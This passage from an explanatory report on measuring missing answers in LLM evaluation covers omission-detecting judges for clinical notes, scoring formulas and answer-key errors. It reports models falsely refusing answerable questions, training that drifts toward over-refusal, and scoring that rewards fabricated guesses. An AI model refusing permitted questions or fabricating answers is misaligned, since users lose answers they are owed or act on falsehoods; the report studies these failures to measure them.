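| Support and completeness | Yes/no | 1 | 0.792 | 0.539 | 40.3 | 31.8 |
| Support and completeness | Yes/no | 8 | 0.869 | 0.591 | 42.3 | 32.1 |
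| Support and completeness | Score | 1 | 0.895 | 0.585 | 4.7 | 5.7 |
| Support and completeness | Score | 8 | 0.939 | 0.634 | 8.3 | 6.5 |

The judges' discrimination was 0.79–0.94 on added or altered facts and 0.50–0.63 on omissions. The low omission scores in the first four rows are unsurprising, since those judges weren't told to look for omissions. The judges in the last four rows were asked about completeness, but the best score was still only 0.634. Asking about completeness made the yes/no judges flag about four times as many notes with omissions, but also about four times as many complete notes.

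Rewording the judge's prompt helped a little. The prompt that the researchers' company uses in production included a statement that omissions are not errors. Deleting that statement lowered detection from 16.4% to 13.1%. Adding an instruction to report clinically significant omissions then raised it to 25.6%. The judge flagged 12.1% of complete notes under all three wordings. The researchers also used a program to rewrite prompts and keep the versions that scored better. Compared with the original prompt, its most promising rewrite scored 5.2 points higher on discrimination for the notes used to select it, but 2.3 points lower on new notes.

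These results come from one cheap GPT model that answered without reasoning first. When it was allowed to reason, one of the single-call designs improved from 0.570 to 0.670 on a subset of the omission pairs. Gemini 3.1 Pro, given the same prompt, scored 0.683 on all the omission pairs and flagged 19.9% of notes with omissions, compared with 2.1% of complete notes. So a better judge notices some omissions. But omissions remained harder to detect than added or altered facts, on which Gemini scored 0.961 and reasoning also improved the GPT model's results.

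### Why "is anything missing?" is hard to answer

If a note records chest pain that the patient never mentioned, the judge can check that sentence against the transcript. But if the note leaves out an allergy to the antibiotic clindamycin, every sentence in it may be true. A generic prompt such as "is anything missing?" doesn't mention the allergy either, so the judge has to find it in the transcript, recognize that it matters and search the note for it. The judge has to do the same for every other fact that might be missing, all within one short reply.

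Models have trouble noticing omissions even when the task requires no medical judgment. *AbsenceBench* (Fu, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2025) gave 14 models an original document and a copy with about a tenth of its lines deleted, and asked which lines were missing. The documents were poems, sequences of numbers and proposed changes to computer code. A simple program that compares the two texts line by line would find every missing line. Gemini 2.5 Flash with reasoning had the best average F1 score, which combines precision and recall, at 71.2%. GPT-4.1 scored 49.3%.

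In a reversed version of the test, three of the models had to find lines from *Harry Potter* that the researchers had inserted. They scored about 99.5% on the poems and at least 86.2% on the code. Their average was about 57 points lower on deletions.

Fu and colleagues suggest that the cause is the attention mechanism, which compares a query from the current position with a key from each token in the context. A deleted line leaves no tokens in the copy, so a query has no key to match at the gap. To test this, they put a marker reading "missing line" wherever they had deleted something. With the markers, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's average score rose from 66.9% to 83.3% and GPT-4.1 mini's from 35.5% to 52.1%.

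That fits the explanation but doesn't prove it, because the markers also show the model where to look and would help whatever the cause. Even with the markers, Claude scored only 64.9% on code. The models tested are from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may do better. A judge of clinical notes can't use markers anyway, because whoever placed them would already have to know what was missing.

Reviewers of answer keys show the same weakness. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Judging Is Not Enumerating*, showed models a list of words that were supposed to share a meaning and asked them to correct it. Some lists were right, some had two wrong words added, and others had two right words removed:

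| Reviewer | Planted extras caught (%) | Planted omissions recovered (%) | Words added per correct list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 70.6 | 10.0 | 1.10 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 86.0 | 14.8 | 1.18 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 86.0 | 37.5 | 5.46 |

The largest model recovered more of the missing words, but it also proposed far more additions to lists that were already correct. Some of those additions may be real synonyms that the reference dictionary lacks.

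Chen and colleagues avoided that problem in a second test, which used a visible list of 15 words and a mechanical rule such as "contains a double letter". GPT-5.1 caught 94.3% of the extra words and recovered 63.6% of the omitted ones, but it also removed words from 64.0% of the correct keys and added words to 54.4% of them. Subtracting these false alarms leaves about 30 percentage points for extra words and 9 for omitted ones, and the 9 points could be due to chance.

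The weakness matters for question answering because judges often compare an answer with a reference answer. If the reference answer to the lease question is only "ninety days' written notice", a judge will give full marks to an answer that leaves out registered post. A model asked to review the reference beforehand probably wouldn't detect the omission.

### Checking against a list of facts

The remedy is to replace the open question with many specific ones, each naming a fact to look for. For the lease, the judge would first list what the clause requires, then check the answer for each item by asking questions such as "Does it give the ninety-day period?" and "Does it say the notice must go by registered post?"

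Fox and colleagues built a pipeline that does this for clinical notes:

1. A model lists the clinically important facts in the transcript without seeing the note. In one test it listed 39 per consultation on average.
2. A second model drops duplicates and unsupported items, which left about 38, and grades how much each fact matters.
3. The judge decides whether each fact is fully present in the note, partly present or absent. The system then takes a second look at the facts it called absent.
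4. The system flags the note if any critical fact is absent.

The last step, applying the rule about critical facts, catches more omissions than flagging notes that cover a low share of the facts. On a held-out subset, the rule caught 20.6% of the notes with omissions at a false-alarm rate of 2.1%. A cutoff on the average share covered, calculated from the same verdicts, caught 7.6% at the same false-alarm rate. One missing fact out of 38 lowers that share by less than three points, and complete notes averaged 95.3% against 92.9% for notes with omissions.

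A list doesn't help much if the judge still gives one overall score. On that subset, adding the list to an ordinary judge's prompt raised discrimination from 0.570 to 0.634. A simpler pipeline that gave a separate verdict on each fact, without the grading step, reached 0.786. By this comparison, the list accounts for about a third of the improvement and the separate verdicts for the rest.

The list must also be selective. Another version checked about 62 facts per consultation and flagged a note if any was not fully covered. It flagged 98.7% of the complete notes, because no real note records everything.

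The pipeline resembles the way the researchers built the benchmark, which could give it an unfair advantage. The 62-fact version is partial evidence against this. It used different prompts and a different model to list the facts, yet its coverage scores separated the pairs about as well as the simpler pipeline's. A physician also reviewed ten notes on which the pipeline and the best ordinary judge disagreed and, without knowing which verdict came from which, agreed with the pipeline every time. But that physician was the study's lead author, and no independent clinician has checked whether the removed facts belonged in the notes.

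### The pipeline and the single call

The second remedy puts the whole procedure into one prompt. The automatic rewriting program had produced this prompt, with instructions to list the transcript's facts and then check each one. It worked poorly at first because the judge had no room to reason. When allowed up to 12,000 tokens for its reply, the judge gave most complete notes a perfect 10, so the researchers could flag any note that scored lower. They ran the judge three times per note and took the majority verdict.

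| | Pipeline | Single call |
|---|---|---|
| Notes with an omission flagged | 24.6% | 36.9% |
| Complete notes flagged | 2.7% | 6.2% |
| Critical omissions flagged | 39.7% | 58.9% |
| Discrimination on added or altered facts | 0.661 | 0.978 |
| Cost per note | $0.45 | $0.046 |
| What a flag contains | The missing fact and its severity | A score below 10 |

Suppose a clinic has 1,000 notes, and 200 of them have an omission. At these rates, the pipeline would correctly flag about 49 of those 200 notes and wrongly flag about 22 of the 800 complete ones. The single call would correctly flag about 74 and wrongly flag about 50. Both methods would miss well over half of the notes with omissions.

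The clinic's choice might depend on who reads the flags. When the pipeline flags a note, a doctor can quickly check whether it mentions the clindamycin allergy, whereas a flag from the single call requires rereading the note against the transcript. The pipeline is poor at spotting invented facts, because adding one to a note doesn't remove any of the facts the pipeline looks for, so it needs a second judge for those. Making the pipeline more sensitive also causes many false alarms. When it also flagged notes that lacked a fact of only moderate importance, it caught 59.0% of the notes with omissions but flagged 35.7% of the complete ones.

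### Facts that survive elsewhere in the note

Both methods fail when a fact is missing from its main place in the note but is still fully restated elsewhere, such as a finding that is missing from the examination section but appears in the doctor's conclusions. The pipeline flagged none of the 57 notes like this, and the single call flagged four, no more than its false-alarm rate would produce.

Whether these count as omissions is debatable, because the note still contains the information. Fox and colleagues reply that the remaining mention was under a different heading in 55 of the 61 such pairs they built, so a doctor who reads only the examination section would miss it. That is a real fault, but closer to misfiling than to silent omission. Excluding these 57 notes raises the pipeline's detection rate to about 31% and the single call's to 44%.

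Many ordinary omissions get through as well. Even when no trace of the fact remained, the single call missed 70 of 150.

### When the list itself has gaps

A judge that works from a list can't check for a fact that the list leaves out. Models also tend to be worse at making lists than at checking items. In one of Chen and colleagues' tests, GPT-5.1 scored 0.932 (F1) when it judged words against a rule one at a time, but 0.673 when it had to list all the words that fit. Letting it reason first raised the second score to 0.976, which may partly explain why the single-call judge needed to reason first.

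An incomplete list might even make a judge less alert. Shah, Kakade and Patel (2026), in *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?*, had judges check answers that cited internet technical standards, some of which newer standards had replaced. The judges always saw the titles, dates and abstracts of both documents. In some runs they also saw a line from a record of replacements, after the researchers had deleted the relevant entry, so the line wrongly described the old standard as in force. The table shows how many of 24 outdated citations each judge caught:

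| Judge | Texts alone | Texts and incomplete record |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 23 | 1 |
| GPT-5.5 | 23 | 9 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 17 | 9 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 13 | 0 |

Warning the judges that the record was incomplete, or labeling it as an unverified note, led every judge except Gemma to catch most of what it had been missing, but false alarms also returned. The effect may be smaller with a list of facts from a consultation, since that differs from an official-looking record. Still, someone who gives a judge a list of required points could add that the list may be incomplete and ask what else the answer lacks.

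### Real notes and human reviewers

The detection rates above come from notes with one planted error each. Fox and colleagues also ran three judges on 261 notes that commercial scribes had written. A separate review had confirmed an omission in 87 of them and found no errors in the other 174.

| Judge | Notes with a confirmed omission flagged (%) | Notes with no known error flagged (%) |
|---|---|---|
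| Best of the eight designs | 29.9 | 9.8 |
| Pipeline | 51.7 | 22.4 |
| Single call | 85.1 | 44.2 |

Some of the apparent false alarms are probably correct, because real notes leave out more than the benchmark's notes do. The pipeline found 2.0 facts absent per real note, compared with 1.1 in the benchmark. Even so, a cutoff chosen on test notes can't be relied on elsewhere. With its cutoff lowered from 10 to 8, the single call flagged 32.2% of the notes with omissions and 5.2% of the others. The pipeline flagged 45 notes with confirmed omissions, and in 34 of them it named a fact that matched the omission the reviewers had found, judging by overlap in wording.

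People also miss many omissions, but perhaps no more often than other errors. PCMedProject's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* describes a study in which Biro and colleagues (2025) gave 20 primary care physicians 18 patient messages with AI-drafted replies, four of which contained errors. According to epocrates, 13 to 15 of the physicians failed to deal adequately with the errors. Fox and colleagues report that the physicians caught roughly a quarter to a third of both omissions and factual errors.

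That study had only four flawed replies, so it could easily have missed a moderate difference between the two kinds of error. The physicians were also editing short messages rather than checking notes against a transcript. In another study that Fox and colleagues cite, clinicians with the source document beside them found 50.4% of omissions.

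## How to score missing answers apart from wrong ones

The seven cases measured missing answers differently, so their figures are not comparable. This table shows what each study counted as missing, which questions it included, and whether it counted wrong answers separately.

| Case | Counted as missing | Counted over | Wrong answers separate? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 2.1 and the planted sentence | Nothing separately; a low grade could mean either error | Answerable questions | No |
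| Balzac's novels | Nothing separately; a zero could mean a missing, wrong or partly correct answer | Answerable questions | No |
| NoMIRACL | "I don't know" | Questions that the retrieved passages answer | No, because the study did not grade full answers |
| Sufficient context (Joren and colleagues) | Empty replies and variations of "I don't know" | All questions, split by whether the text was enough | Yes |
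| ContractEval | "No related clause" | Questions with a marked clause | Yes, but wrong and incomplete text count together |
| Data extraction from trials (Li and colleagues) | Blank fields, apparently including false "not specified" entries | All extraction errors | Yes |
| Clinical notes (Fox and colleagues) | A fact that the researchers removed from a note | Notes with a planted omission | Yes, in separate pairs of notes |

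The Claude and Balzac scores can't give a missing-answer rate because each combines every kind of failure in one number. The others have different denominators. ContractEval's rate is a share of the questions that have a clause, while Li and colleagues' 87.8% is a share of all errors. A system with 500 errors and one with 50,000 could both have that figure.

The studies also differ in how much text they expect the model to answer from. If the search misses the answer, NoMIRACL counts "I don't know" as correct, whereas a test of the complete system would count it as a missing answer.

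### The rates

A test needs both answerable and unanswerable questions, and a label for every reply. The main rates are then:

missing-answer rate = (false absence claims + abstentions) / answerable questions

wrong-answer rate = wrong answers / answerable questions

fabrication rate = fabricated answers / unanswerable questions

true share of "not found" replies = true absence claims / all absence claims

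NoMIRACL's two rates measure nearly the same things as the missing-answer and fabrication rates. A low fabrication rate means little by itself, because a model can get one by refusing every question, as the faithfulness score in the Balzac test showed. Someone who has just read "the lease does not say" can use the true share to see how often such a reply is correct.

Measuring how often a model fabricates answers requires separate questions about facts that are not in the documents, because two models can score about the same on answerable questions but fabricate at very different rates. *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?* (Roig, 2026) tested 35 open models on documents generated from a database, with questions about facts that were in them and about people and details that were not. With texts of 32,000 tokens, GLM 4.5 Air answered 91.5% of the single-document questions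 correctly and Llama 3.1 70B answered 90.2%. But GLM fabricated answers to 3.4% of the questions about absent facts, and Llama to 49.5%.

Roig's score for answerable questions still combines wrong answers with false "not found" replies. GLM failed on 8.5% of those questions, but the published figure doesn't show how many of the failures were of each kind.

Some replies fit none of the labels. Given 128,000 tokens of text and set to always choose the likeliest next word, Llama 3.1 8B failed to finish 14% of its replies within the length limit, apparently because it was repeating itself. In these cases the model gave no answer, but it neither abstained nor claimed that anything was absent. It's best to count such failures separately because they need a different fix.

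Silent omissions need a smaller unit than the whole answer. The tester first lists the elements that a full answer must contain. For ending the lease, these are the ninety days, the written form and the registered post. Then:

omission rate = required elements left out / required elements in the questions answered

The tester splits this rate by whether the reply indicates that something is missing. "Ninety days' written notice" silently leaves out one of three elements. "Ninety days' written notice; the lease also has rules on how to send it" leaves out the same element but discloses the gap. The tester excludes questions that got no answer, because the missing-answer rate already includes them. An element that the reply states incorrectly counts as an error, not an omission.

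Suppose a system gives 112 answers that contain nothing false, and each should have three elements, for a total of 336. If it leaves out 42 elements and discloses 12 of those omissions, its omission rate is 12.5%, with 8.9% of all elements omitted silently and 3.6% omitted with disclosure. The list of elements has to be drawn from the document before anyone grades the answers, because judges miss most omissions when asked only whether something is missing.

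### Two systems with the same accuracy

A hypothetical test has 200 questions, 140 of them answerable. For simplicity, every reply without an answer is a "not found" claim about the document.

| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers to answerable questions | 112 | 112 |
| Wrong answers | 8 | 22 |
| False "not found" replies | 20 | 6 |
| Correct "not found" replies to the other 60 questions | 54 | 54 |
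| **Accuracy** | 83% | 83% |
| **Missing-answer rate** | 14.3% | 4.3% |
| **Wrong-answer rate** | 5.7% | 15.7% |
| **Fabrication rate** | 10% | 10% |
| **True share of "not found" replies** | 73% | 90% |

Both systems handle 166 of the 200 questions correctly, so they have the same accuracy. But A leaves more than three times as many answerable questions unanswered as B does, while B gives almost three times as many wrong answers as A.

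The true share depends on what people ask. If u is the share of questions that are unanswerable, f the fabrication rate and m the missing-answer rate, then

true share = u(1 − f) / (u(1 − f) + (1 − u)m).

The test has u = 0.3. If only 20 of 200 questions were unanswerable, u would fall to 0.1, and the share of "not found" replies that are true would fall to about 41% for A and 70% for B. Most of A's "not found" replies would then be false, even though neither system had changed. A developer who tests with many unanswerable questions will therefore overestimate how far users can trust such a reply.

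Which system is better depends on how much harm each type of error does. If a wrong answer has a penalty of 4 and a missing one has a penalty of 1, A's penalties on answerable questions total 8 × 4 + 20 = 52 and B's total 22 × 4 + 6 = 94, so A is better. If the penalties are reversed, A's total is 88 and B's is 46, so B is better. If both penalties are 1, the systems tie at 28. Fabricated answers don't affect the comparison, because each system gives six.

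How much harm a missing answer does depends largely on what happens next. *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026) points out that if someone else decides the cases a system declines, the system and that person should be judged by their combined result. A paralegal who reads the lease after every "not found" spends an hour on each one, but if nobody reads it, the tenant may lose the right to leave early.

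A test of this size also leaves a lot of room for chance. A standard 95% interval for a rate p measured on n questions, called the Wilson interval, is

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n), with z = 1.96.

The 95% confidence interval for the rate of missing answers is about 9% to 21% for A (20 of 140) and about 2% to 9% for B (6 of 140). Since both systems answered the same questions, a tester should also compare them question by question, which makes a real difference easier to detect.

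Real tests often have fewer questions. *MARO* (2026) tested several versions of a system on 100 questions about Korean policy reports, only ten of them unanswerable. The version with a strict instruction to refuse declined all ten, but it also declined 18 or 19 of the 90 answerable questions in each run. The interval for 18 of 90 is 13% to 29%. By the same formula, zero fabrications in ten questions is compatible with a true fabrication rate as high as 28%. Repeating the test doesn't remove this uncertainty, because each run uses the same questions, so *MARO* gives an interval for each run instead of pooling the runs.

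The *MARO* results also show how a single average can hide a missing-answer problem. On the 90 answerable questions, two less strict versions scored about 0.1 points higher than the strict one on a 0-to-2 scale. Including the ten unanswerable questions reversed the order, with the less strict versions scoring slightly lower over all 100. None of these differences was statistically clear.

### Separating search from reading

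A missing-answer rate doesn't show whether to fix the search or the model. If r is the share of answerable questions whose passage reached the model, m₀ the missing-answer rate without the passage and m₁ the rate with it, then

missing-answer rate = (1 − r)m₀ + r·m₁.

With r = 0.9, m₀ = 0.8 and m₁ = 0.05, the missing-answer rate is 0.08 + 0.045, or 12.5%. Search fails on a tenth of the questions but causes nearly two-thirds of the missing answers. Perfect search would lower the rate to 5%, while a model that never missed an answer in the retrieved text would lower it only to 8%.

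Lowering m₀ would also reduce the missing-answer rate, but this would usually be harmful. With a lower m₀, the model more often answers from memory or guesses when it hasn't received the passage, so some missing answers become wrong ones.

The tester should measure r in the text the model received. For *CRAG*, researchers estimated that the first five web pages contained the needed facts for about 69% of questions, and all 50 pages for 85%. With the m₀ and m₁ from the example, those values of r would give missing-answer rates of about 28% and 16%. But in a test of simple systems with 50 pages per question, the answers to over 30% of the questions were in the search results but did not fit in the prompt. A tester who measured r in the search results would have blamed the model for missing these answers.

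In *MARO*, about half of the strict version's false refusals came after the search had found supporting evidence. Its 20% missing-answer rate therefore splits into about 10 points from the search stage and 10 from the answering stage. The paper attributes the refusals made despite evidence to the strict instruction.

Running the refused questions again can show whether the model could have answered them. In *Can LLMs Refuse Questions They Do Not Know?*, Pan, Xu and colleagues (2025) ask a model a set of questions, then repeat the ones it refused with a prompt that doesn't allow refusal. If model A left 20 questions unanswered and gets 15 right on the second try, it was probably too cautious. If it gets only three right, it probably didn't have the passage or couldn't use it. Some of the second answers will be lucky guesses. Pan and colleagues also tested mostly factual knowledge, rather than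 questions about documents.

They use the second run to calculate a "Refusal Index", the rank correlation between how likely a model is to refuse a question and how likely it is to get it wrong. A high value means that the model tends to refuse the questions it would get wrong, however often it refuses. They compared the index with an F-score that combines accuracy over all questions with accuracy on those attempted. When they changed the prompt to make five models more or less willing to refuse, the F-score shifted by 0.54 on average, ignoring direction, and the Refusal Index by 0.18. The index is useful for comparing models, but it doesn't measure how often answers are missing, which is what a user notices.

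### Penalties for wrong answers

Many tests combine the outcomes into one score. *CRAG* gives 1 point for a perfect answer, 0.5 for one with minor, harmless errors, 0 for a missing answer and −1 for an incorrect one, on the grounds that incorrect answers damage users' trust more than missing ones.

Systems with similar total scores can differ widely in how often they give no answer and how often they give a wrong one. In *CRAG*'s test of commercial systems, ChatGPT Plus scored 41.5 and Meta's system 41.4. ChatGPT Plus gave no answer to 1.9% of the questions and an incorrect answer to 25.0%, compared with 21.8% and 16.0% for Meta's system.

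The size of the penalty can also decide whether a change looks like an improvement. GPT-4 Turbo answered 33.5% of *CRAG*'s questions correctly without any search results, and 43.6% with web pages and a database. Its missing answers fell from 53.0% to 26.3%, but its incorrect ones rose from 13.5% to 30.1%, and its score fell from 20.0 to 13.4. If an error costs λ points, the two versions tie when

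33.5 − 13.5λ = 43.6 − 30.1λ,

which gives λ ≈ 0.61. With a smaller penalty the search results help, and with a larger one they do harm.

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) proposes stating the penalty in the question. The model should answer only if it is more than t confident, because a mistake loses t/(1 − t) points, a correct answer earns 1 and "I don't know" earns 0. At t = 0.75, a mistake loses 3 points. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues call such questions "open rubric" in the version published in *Nature*, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (2026).

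Under these rules, a false claim that the document lacks an answer can go unpenalized. *CRAG* lists "I'm sorry I can't find ..." among missing answers, so a grader might well give "the lease does not say" the same score of zero. On the answerable questions in the worked example, A would then score 112 − 8 = 104 and B 112 − 22 = 90. If the grader instead counted false "not found" replies as incorrect, A's 20 such replies would lower its score to 84, and B would also score 84.

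The same problem affects a single question. Suppose a model is 70% sure that the notice period is ninety days, and t is 0.75. Answering has an expected score of 0.7 − 0.3 × 3 = −0.2. If "the lease does not say" counts as declining, it scores 0, so the model can expect a higher score for a false statement about the lease than for an answer that is probably right.

The grading prompt in *RAGXplain* (2025), a tool for diagnosing retrieval systems, is even more lenient. It gives 5 out of 5 to any reply stating that the question can't be answered because the context lacks the information. Under that rule, A would get a perfect score on 132 of the 140 answerable questions and B on 118. The rule could make sense for grading how the model responds after a failed search, but it would be a misleading measure of the complete system.

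There is good reason to penalize wrong answers more than "I don't know", because guessing is always the better strategy when a test gives both zero. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* found that nine of the ten popular benchmarks it reviewed gave no credit for "I don't know". The paper also cites a test of factual knowledge on which OpenAI's o4-mini was slightly more accurate than GPT-5-mini. Someone choosing by accuracy would have picked o4-mini, even though over three-quarters of its answers were wrong and GPT-5-mini made far fewer errors.

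The proposals also don't require graders to excuse false claims that a document lacks an answer. The 2025 paper defines a hallucination as a plausible falsehood, so "the lease does not say" counts as one when the lease does say. Its example of declining to answer is "I don't know", which makes no claim about a document. *CRAG*'s choice is also reasonable for web search, where a user told "I can't find it" can still look elsewhere. According to the 2025 paper, the categories correct, incorrect and "I don't know" are incomplete, and the ideal penalty depends on the application and its users.

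One solution is to grade a claim that the document lacks the information as an answer. With a confidence threshold t, "The lease does not say" would earn 1 point if true and lose t/(1 − t) points if false, while "I did not find it in the pages I was given" would score 0. At t = 0.75, the model should make the first claim only if it is more than 75% sure that the information is not in the lease. A model that has seen six passages of an 80-page lease would seldom have grounds for that much confidence.

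But this would only turn false claims into abstentions, and the tenant would still have no answer. With t between 0 and 1, an abstention never scores less than a mistake, so these rules can't represent the buyer in a contract review who would rather read a surplus clause than miss a real one. For that, the score has to charge for missing answers too. Let q be the probability that the document contains an answer and p the probability that the model's proposed answer is right. If a wrong answer costs w, a fabricated one f and a missing one m, answering is better when

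w(q − p) + f(1 − q) < mq.

Suppose q = 0.8 and p = 0.6. If the penalty is 4 for a wrong or fabricated answer and 1 for a missing one, the expected penalty is 1.6 for answering and 0.8 for declining, so the model should decline. If the penalties are 1 and 4 instead, the expected penalty is 0.4 for answering and 3.2 for declining, so the model should answer.

### Whether models respond to the penalties

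Kalai and colleagues tested open rubrics, which state the scoring rule in the question, on four models, including Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5. They used 4,326 factual questions and no documents, and compared ordinary replies with a safeguard in which the model answers twice and abstains if its answers disagree. The safeguard reduced both errors and accuracy, so a developer looking only at accuracy would have rejected it. With open rubrics, the safeguard improved the score at every penalty for wrong answers they tested, including zero, where the model chose the better of its two answers instead of abstaining.

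The models also abstained more as the stated threshold rose. But at penalties of 3 and 9 points, all four scored below zero without the safeguard, so they would have done better by never answering.

Other models respond less precisely to the threshold. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (2026) found that raising it barely changed how often open models abstained on answerable questions. The paper also cites an earlier result where GPT-4o abstained on 47% of questions at a threshold of only 10%. How a prompt offers abstention can matter more than the stakes. In one test, an explicit "I don't know" instruction made Llama-3-8B answer far fewer questions. A developer who adds a scoring rule to a prompt may therefore increase missing answers without gaining much control over them.

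Scores also shape models when developers use them as training rewards. *Abstain-R1* (2026) reports that a model trained with no penalty for wrongly abstaining became the best at refusing unanswerable questions, but its false refusals rose substantially and its accuracy on answerable questions dropped sharply. Adding a penalty reduced the false refusals. A penalty of 1 worked better on answerable questions than a penalty of 0.5, and the model still did well on unanswerable ones.

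*Cross-Agent Learning Signals Enable Coordinated Role-Decomposed LLM Training* (2026) explains why such training drifts toward refusal. A model can earn the reward for abstaining just by recognizing that the evidence is insufficient, but on an answerable question it has to both accept the evidence and answer correctly. To counter this, the paper adds irrelevant passages to some answerable examples, so that the model learns to answer even when the evidence is messy.

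### How users react to refusals

Tuning a system on user ratings can reward it for guessing, which penalties for wrong answers are meant to discourage. In *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"*, 599 people each rated 18 replies to general-knowledge questions. They were most satisfied with correct answers, then with hallucinated ones, and least with refusals, even though they rated the hallucinations as less accurate than the correct answers.

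When two of the 18 replies were refusals, giving a reason ("as I couldn't find sufficient relevant information" or a mention of conflicting information) raised satisfaction with refusals from 1.23 to 1.91 on a five-point scale. When four were refusals, the rise from 1.24 to 1.41 was not statistically significant. Refusing also did not increase trust in the other answers, which people rated as no more accurate than those from a system that always answered.

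Satisfaction is a poor estimate of the harms in the worked example because the participants had nothing at stake, while a tenant who acts on a wrong notice period has something to lose. The participants also didn't rate whether the refusals were true, so the study can't show how readily people believe a false "not found".

### Errors in the answer key

All these rates depend on the tester knowing which questions the documents answer. In *MMLongBench-Doc-V2*, Mingtian Zhang (2026) reviewed a test of 1,082 questions about long PDFs and corrected 106 entries. Fourteen questions marked "Not answerable" had an answer in the document, and two questions with recorded answers had none in the document. One question appeared twice, with the answer "46%" in one entry and "Not answerable" in the other, although the document gives the figure on page 97.

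The original test had about 223 questions marked unanswerable, but 14 of them did have answers. A system that answered every question correctly would therefore have had a fabrication rate of about 6%, while one that missed those 14 answers would have got full credit for its false "not found" replies.

Suppose four of the 60 unanswerable questions in the worked example turn out to have answers, and A replied "not found" to all four. A's missing-answer rate then rises from 14.3% to 16.7% (24 of 144), and the share of its "not found" replies that are correct falls from 73% to 68%.

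Zhang also found 16 incomplete answer keys, which left out items or an equally correct form of the answer. When a key is missing an item, a grader can overlook a reply's silent omission of that item or mark a fuller reply wrong.

Questions about quantity cause a subtler problem because zero can be an answer. Of the 287 questions that began "how many", the answer key was "0" for 14 that asked about something absent and "Not answerable" for 56, often of the same form. For one brochure, the key was "0" for the number of dogs and cats on one page but "Not answerable" for the number of people with sunglasses on another.

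Zhang accepts "none" as an answer if the place the question names exists and the thing asked about is verifiably absent from it. For example, "none" is correct when a question asks how many bicycles are in a street photograph that has no bicycles. If a question asks about page 200 of a shorter document, "none" wrongly implies that the page exists. Zhang applied this rule to all 208 questions marked unanswerable in the revised test and widened the answer key for 14 of them. He recommends checking mechanically that the thing is absent, because one question's key passed two reviews before such a check found an item that was supposed to be absent.

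The share of bad answer keys in the original test is still unknown. Zhang found the errors by checking confident answers from one system that had been marked wrong. This method is efficient, but it doesn't give a random sample, and some errors are harder to find this way. For example, if the key records an answer that the document doesn't support, a system that rightly declines to answer leaves no confident answer to check.

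Roig's method avoids much of this work because documents generated from a database come with an answer key. But they may lack the ambiguous wording and badly scanned tables that cause missing answers in real documents. A practical compromise is to have a person check every disputed reply against the page, including "not found" replies that the key counts as correct.

### Testing whether the reader was told

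Few studies record whether a reply discloses what it leaves out. Cahyono (2026), in *Remembered as Brief*, did so for 100 questions about everyday decisions, such as where to set up a generator during a power cut. Each question had two or three items critical to the answer. Two judge models marked each item as present, vague or absent, and also marked whether the reply signaled that it had left something out. The questions were not about documents, but the scoring would also work for questions that are.

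An item counted as dropped only if both judges marked it absent, and an omission as silent only if neither saw a signal. With one reply per question, the rates are

missing rate = replies that drop at least one critical item / all replies

silent omission rate = replies that drop at least one critical item with no signal / all replies.

These figures are shares of replies, so they are higher than the share of elements left out. If a system leaves out each element 10% of the time, independently, then 1 − 0.9³, or about 27%, of its three-element answers will lack at least one element. Reporting both the per-reply and per-element rates avoids confusion.

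Cahyono varied only what the assistant remembered about the user. A stored note that the user "prefers short, simple answers" raised Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite's missing rate from 16% to 64%, and GPT-6 Luna's from 4% to 12%. Across the five models tested, 78–96% of the replies that dropped a critical item with this note contained no sign of the omission. In the generator case, a stored preference against warnings reduced Gemini's reply to "Under an eave or awning", with no mention of carbon monoxide.

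Telling the reader about a gap is much easier than filling it. Cahyono tried two remedies with a stronger set of cues, in which the assistant remembered an anxious user who liked brevity and the question itself asked for a simple answer. One was an instruction to keep important information and to say in one line if details were left out. The other had the model list the points the user must know before it saw the user's preferences, then write a short answer that included them. This table shows the missing rate, with the silent omission rate in brackets where Cahyono gives an exact figure:

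| Model | No remedy (%) | One-line instruction (%) | Must-know points first (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 68 (54) | 58 (5) | 44 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 47 (39) | 31 | 19 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 26 (22) | 26 | 17 |

With the instruction, the silent omission rate fell to between 2% and 8% for every model. Reporting only silent omissions would have made the problem look nearly solved, even though Gemini still left a critical item out of more than half of its replies. Listing the points first restored more of the content in four of the five models, but required one extra model call.

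The disclosure figures are less reliable than the others. The two judges gave the same verdict on disclosure 81% of the time, but their kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance on a scale where 1 is perfect, was 0.25, compared with 0.63 for critical items. Requiring both judges to agree makes the counts cautious, but it doesn't settle what should count as disclosure. "Some details omitted" and "check how the lease says to send the notice" both disclose a gap, but only the second shows the tenant where to look. A tester could ask people to mark whether the reply names the missing subject, which is probably easier to agree on than whether it hints at a gap.
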